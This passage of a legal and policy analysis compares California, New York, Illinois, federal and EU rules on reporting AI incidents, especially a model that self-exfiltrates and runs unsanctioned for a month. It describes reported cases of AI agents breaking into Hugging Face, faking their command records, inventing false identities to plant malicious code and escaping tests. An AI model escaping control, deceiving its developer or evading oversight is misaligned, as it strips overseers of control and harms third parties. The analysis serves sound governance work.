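New York's legislature won a 72-hour reporting deadline, although Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A developer must report once it has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if its investigation isn't finished. Reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the legislature's version.

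Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same four kinds of incident. Developers must report them to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits of compliance, starting in January 2028, a year after the reporting rules take effect.

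The table shows how each version would treat the harmless month.

| Law or draft | Status | Events it covers without actual harm | Must the developer report the harmless month? | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Unrequested autonomous behavior, escaped weights or failed controls that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | Probably, if the model was dangerous | 72 hours |
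| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | Narrowed before passage | Any exfiltration of weights, and any deception that subverts the developer's controls outside a test for it | Yes | 15 days |
| California SB 53, as enacted | In force since January 1, 2026 | Deception that subverts controls and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if the model deceived its developer and showed that risk | 15 days |
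| New York RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | Rewritten in March 2026 | Much the same list as SB 1047, if the event is evidence of increased risk | Probably, if the model was dangerous | 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | In force from January 1, 2027 | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Reporting rules in force from January 1, 2027 | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours |

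Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three enacted laws as a de facto national standard, since the large developers operate in all three states. If so, the standard is narrow. Legislators in both California and New York considered the broader wording and dropped it.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

Only California's law was in force in July 2026, but the three laws share a definition, so Arnold and Llerena could assess the break-in under all of them at once. They set aside the three clauses that require actual harm and checked whether the break-in met each part of the deception clause.

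They thought the agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, though the public evidence in July was inconclusive. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because ExploitGym measures hacking skill in a closed environment and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and an attack with limited costs and no injuries is far less severe than one that causes 50 deaths.

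They concluded that the laws arguably did not require a report. An event must meet every condition in the clause, so modest doubts about each one combine into a larger doubt. If a company's lawyers judged the three conditions 70%, 80% and 30% likely to be met, and treated them as independent, the chance of meeting all three would be only about 17%.

Evidence from August slightly strengthens the case for deception, because Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had faked parts of their own command records. It gives much less support for the condition about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" suggests that the company learned something about loss of control, but the legal condition concerns mass casualties or enormous losses.

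Another gap is that the clause covers only deception aimed at the model's developer. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to get malicious code into a real project. This was clearly deception, but its target was the project's maintainer.

Little had changed by the end of November. Fischer and Presta (2026) judged in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), that no breakout so far had "clearly met that bar". A company could still have reported a borderline case to be safe, and the public would not necessarily know, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals every year, starting in 2027.

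### Deadlines and proposals to widen reporting

A shorter deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials on July 20, and the company announced its involvement the next day. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4, and a 72-hour deadline on July 23.

Companies were slower to disclose other cases. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal before telling the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized, admitting that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation.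 New York's reasonable-belief rule would forbid that kind of delay if the breach counted as an incident, but the report would go to a New York agency, not to the Australian government.

Besides changing the list of reportable events, Arnold and Llerena want the laws to focus less on product releases and more on models that companies use only internally, like the one behind most of the July attack. Where a full report would distract staff from stopping an incident, the law could require a simple notice first and the details later. Agencies would also need the power to investigate, because the current laws require reports to contain little more than a date and a brief summary.

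Arnold and Llerena also want reports to reach people who can use them. Some state laws restrict how agencies share what they learn about companies' internal use of models, although the federal government is better placed to deal with a threat to national security. They would also let governments warn other companies that have the same software flaw.

Regulators have little room to make such changes themselves. Gluck notes that New York's act lets its regulator write rules, while California's lets a state department recommend new definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The California department's power doesn't cover the definition of an incident. New York's regulator might clarify what counts as deception, but it could hardly remove the words "death or bodily injury" from a statute. A duty to report harmless rogue operations would probably need new legislation.

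### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Fischer and Presta observe that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. When an AI system acts by itself, it may be impossible to identify such a person. The law therefore becomes less useful the more clearly an event meets the "autonomous" part of the definition of rogue operation.

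One Senate bill has a definition that needs no damage at all. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on the same day that Newsom signed SB 53. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set;
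- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operates beyond the scope that its designers or operators intended;
- pursues goals different from those they intended;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last item mentions harm. The model's month on the rented servers fits at least the item about scope, and the developer would not have to predict what the model might do next. The bill also counts attempts, so an escape that failed within minutes would be an "adverse AI incident".

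The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is broad enough to cover events that are not rogue operations. A chatbot that writes four paragraphs when a user asked for three has behaved contrary to its instructions, though this is a minor annoyance at most. The agent that checked flight prices past its end date because of a bug operated beyond its intended scope. The coding agent that deleted a company's database broke the rules its operators had set. Because the bill defines an AI system as any "model, program, or tool" in the field of AI, even a spam filter that blocks a legitimate invoice has arguably entered a loss-of-control scenario.

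A lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise" narrows the definition by implying that the first six items must also be unpredictable and harmful to humanity. That reading would exclude the chatbot and the spam filter, but also the harmless escape, and it would make the first six items almost redundant.

The bill's broad definition causes fewer problems than it would in a reporting law, because the bill does not require companies to report incidents. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data or weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Officials would use the definition to collect data on how likely each model is to cause an adverse incident.

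Even for that purpose, the definition is too loose to be informative. Suppose a model disobeys one instruction in a thousand. Over 10,000 instructions, the chance that it disobeys at least once is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. A model ten times as reliable would still have a 63% chance. Almost every model would get a high score for loss of control, so the score would be little help in judging whether any of them could escape.

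SB 1047 and New York's original bill had the same kind of broad category, but they excluded trivial cases by tying it to the risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly excludes them by requiring injuries. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has neither limit. It could instead require that the system also keep itself running without authorization, which would exclude the chatbot, the spam filter and the deleted database but still cover the month of harmless operation.

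The bill would also require the Department of Energy to report to Congress on the self-replication capabilities it found in tests, and to propose ways to monitor hardware and cloud computing. These provisions address rogue operation more directly than the bill's definition does, but they would measure what models could do rather than record actual incidents.

### Newer proposals in Congress

Three more recent proposals would go further than testing. According to the publication Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by early December.

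The three bills are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Approval at release can come too late to prevent rogue operation, because an internal copy can start running without permission months before the model is ready for customers.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, fits the problem better. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see an internal rogue operation without waiting for the company to decide whether it was reportable. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. "Unintended" is close to "unsanctioned", and the provision doesn't require mass casualties. But it does require a third party with a complaint, and the owner of a server may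 not have one if the model rented it and paid the bills on time.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI under existing law on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

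That allegation concerns what OpenAI did before the attack, an earlier stage than the reporting laws cover. If the issue is whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, the signs of a message board that its staff saw in May and June matter a great deal. California will presumably argue that a careful company would have stopped testing then. OpenAI can reply that agents leaving messages in folder names did not make an attack on another company foreseeable.

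A lawsuit can also reveal far more than an incident report, since a court can order a company to hand over internal records and make its employees testify. But a lawsuit is slow, and California still has to prove its case. The state also had an identifiable victim. If the agents had spent those days on a rented server without affecting anyone, California could have made the same complaint about OpenAI's safeguards, but it would have had a much harder time showing a court any injury.

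## European law

OpenAI notified European authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, although California officials said it did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Lawyers disagree about whether European law required the notification. The European Union's rules on AI incidents are in several documents, which place the harm endpoint at different events and are not all legally binding.

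### The AI Act requires harm

The main document is the AI Act, which is binding. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes its Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
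- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The duty normally applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

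The European definition covers more kinds of harm than California's. None of California's clauses would cover a rogue operation that stole $900 million, but the European definition would very likely count it as serious harm to property. The item on fundamental rights doesn't require the breach to be serious. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a fairly small leak of personal data might qualify. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticized the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

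However, the list covers only harm that has already occurred. A model that copied itself to rented servers and did legitimate programming work there for a month would not have caused a serious incident, though a lawyer might argue that it had if one of the jobs involved customers' personal data.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) has the same limitation. It concerns a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. The Commission describes this duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns, but providers only have to report serious incidents. The warning therefore comes early only for people who might be harmed after the first serious incident.

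### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that companies following the Code comply with the Act. Under the Code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

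The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess. One is loss of control, which it defines as risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition doesn't require any deaths, costs or victims, so a model that its developer couldn't switch off would fit it even if the model was only doing honest work on a rented server. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control in nearly the same words.

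Harm becomes relevant when the definition is unclear, because signatories must then interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk, which involves negative effects on health, safety, rights or society. The phrase "risks from" also suggests that losing control is a source of danger rather than the harm itself.

Barrett and colleagues quote this definition and describe a view, which they attribute to Gomez, that losing control of an AI is in itself a psychological harm that people should prevent regardless of any other consequences. This view is close to the catastrophe version of the proposal, but it has the awkward implication that an undetected rogue operation would do less of this harm than a detected one, because people can't be distressed by an escape they don't know about.

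The Code's definition of loss of control mostly affects what companies do before any incident occurs. Signatories have to work out how people could lose control of a model, analyze the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. They must do this in full before release and run lighter checks throughout the model's life. The Code lists a model's abilities to operate autonomously, evade human oversight and copy itself among the possible sources of risk. A company must assess loss of control even if it expects no damage, but it doesn't have to report every loss of control that occurs.

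### Whether a company must report self-exfiltration

The Code has separate rules for reporting, with deadlines that depend on the kind of event. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
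| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code's glossary defines "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as access to or transfer of weights from secure storage "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". A signatory therefore has five days to report that its model has copied itself to an outside server, half the time it has to report a death. As in California, the period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement.

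Where the Code uses a term that the AI Act defines, the Act's definition prevails. The Act defines "serious incident" by a list of harms that doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. A company could therefore argue that it has to report an exfiltration only if one of the listed harms results. In that case, the five-day rule would only shorten the deadline for reporting harms that result from a breach.

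Others read the Code more broadly. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists major cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration, as serious incidents alongside deaths and severe injuries. The Commission's non-binding guidelines for general-purpose models also count cybersecurity breaches. The broad reading fits the Code's purpose better, because stolen weights often cause no damage at first and signatories have promised to interpret the Code with the aim of reducing systemic risk. A careful company would report within five days, but one that refused would still have a respectable argument, since the Act is the only one of these documents that binds it.

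The report would be much more useful than the brief statement California requires. According to act legal, the first report must cover what the company knows about when the incident started and ended, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, and the company's response, along with any recommendations the company has for the authorities. A later root cause analysis must describe the inputs, the model's outputs, and any safeguards that failed.

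Samwald and colleagues also require an update at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If nobody could stop an escaped copy for six months after the first report, the company would have to send about six updates. The AI Office would therefore have a record of how long the operation lasted, even though duration doesn't affect whether the company must report it.

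### What the breach rule misses

The five-day rule depends on what happens to a model's weights rather than on whether the model is operating without approval. It covers a copy that sits idle on an outside server, even though no operation has begun. It probably doesn't apply if an agent uses its company's normal channels to start unapproved copies of itself and keeps them running for a year, because the weights never leave secure storage through unauthorized access.

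The case is less clear if the agent itself takes the weights from storage and runs them on another machine in the same data center. The glossary covers "access" as well as transfer, so this could be self-exfiltration. The company might reply that the breach wasn't serious because the weights never left its building.

If an internal operation did no harm, the company could treat it as a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety framework if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. They must send any updated framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, with an explanation of the changes. The AI Office could therefore learn that something had gone wrong, though it might not get a full account.

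The Code's security rules could also help a company find a rogue operation. Signatories must keep a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. If the registry is complete, an investigator could show that a copy was unauthorized by confirming that it wasn't listed. But the registry can't reveal a copy on an outside server if the alert failed when the weights were taken.

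### The dispute over the Hugging Face break-in

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026) takes a contrary view in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, published by a firm that trains companies in AI compliance.

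One doubt is whether the attack did the kind of harm the rules require. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and some private data. Under the broad reading of the Code, a serious cyberattack is enough. Under the Act alone, the data theft might count as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Serious harm to property is harder to show, since Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

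The Act may also not apply to a model that is still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

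The Commission disagrees, and told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties begin with a model's large pre-training run and continue until the model's retirement. The Code supports this view, since its signatories recognize that they should manage risks during development, before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to models that the Act excludes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. The Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market, which are hard to apply to an unreleased model that attacks a real company.

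Even someone who thinks the Act excludes research models could argue that it covered this break-in, because a few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Those agents used a version with some safeguards switched off, but the Code generally treats versions of a model with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. This argument would not apply to an attack that involved only unreleased models, although the victim might suffer the same harm.

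This would be a strange limit on the law, since a rogue operation can start inside a company long before the model goes on sale.

The disagreement extends to two less harmful incidents. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the AI Act required. If the Commission thinks the Act required one, it is reading the law broadly. But *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places the agents' activity on the German-language wiki below the Act's threshold. That judgment is easier to defend, since thousands of posts on a dormant wiki hardly amount to serious harm to property.

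Gori also raises a problem with compensation. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. A rogue operation is unauthorized by definition, so the developer might be able to use this argument to avoid paying victims. Gori leaves open whether a developer can simply say that it didn't want the event to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

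### Whether the EU is investigating

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. These went to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. They covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

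dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on October 9 that the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. According to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

No formal EU investigation of the companies was under way as of December 6. A Commission spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" the companies, and other outlets repeated the word, but this was true only in the everyday sense that the Commission was trying to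 find out what had happened. The Commission would know whether it had opened formal proceedings, and its statement is also more recent. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January.

The Commission's requests may cover events that companies don't have to report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes a November report that the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. A company could disclose a harmless escape when asked for the number of incidents, but only if it knows about the escape and counts it as an incident. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding obligations rely on companies'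 own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

If the Commission found a violation in formal proceedings, it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would let the Commission act without proving that they were serious incidents. The Commission would still have to overcome the objection about unreleased models.

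The AI Office can also require safeguards, and restrict or recall a dangerous model on the EU market. A recall would not affect a copy on a rented server. It might not achieve much inside the company either. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could say it had shut down one model and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict models' internet access until companies fix their safety problems, which would at least make it harder for the next model to escape.

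### The harmless month under each instrument

Suppose the developer has signed the Code and finds the copy on rented servers on day 30, before it has harmed anyone. If the broad reading is correct, the developer must report the escape by day 35. The table compares this case with one in which a model runs without permission for the same month inside the developer's own data center, through the developer's normal channels.

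| Instrument | Legal status | What it covers | Copy on rented servers | Copy inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, serious incidents | Binding | Events that have led to a listed harm | No report required | No report required |
| Draft guidance on Article 73 | Non-binding draft for high-risk systems | The same harms | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Code of Practice, loss of control | Voluntary | Risks from people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | A risk to assess, with no separate duty to report | The same, if staff could not reliably stop it |
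| Code of Practice, cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary | Serious breaches, including self-exfiltration | Report within five days, on the broad reading | Probably no report |
| Commission's guidelines | Not binding | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | Counts if the breach is serious | Probably does not count |
| AI Office's requests for information | Enforcement power since August 2026 | Whatever the AI Office asks about | Could come out in a reply | Could come out in a reply |
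| Product Liability Directive | Binding | Compensation for damage | No claim without a victim | No claim without a victim |
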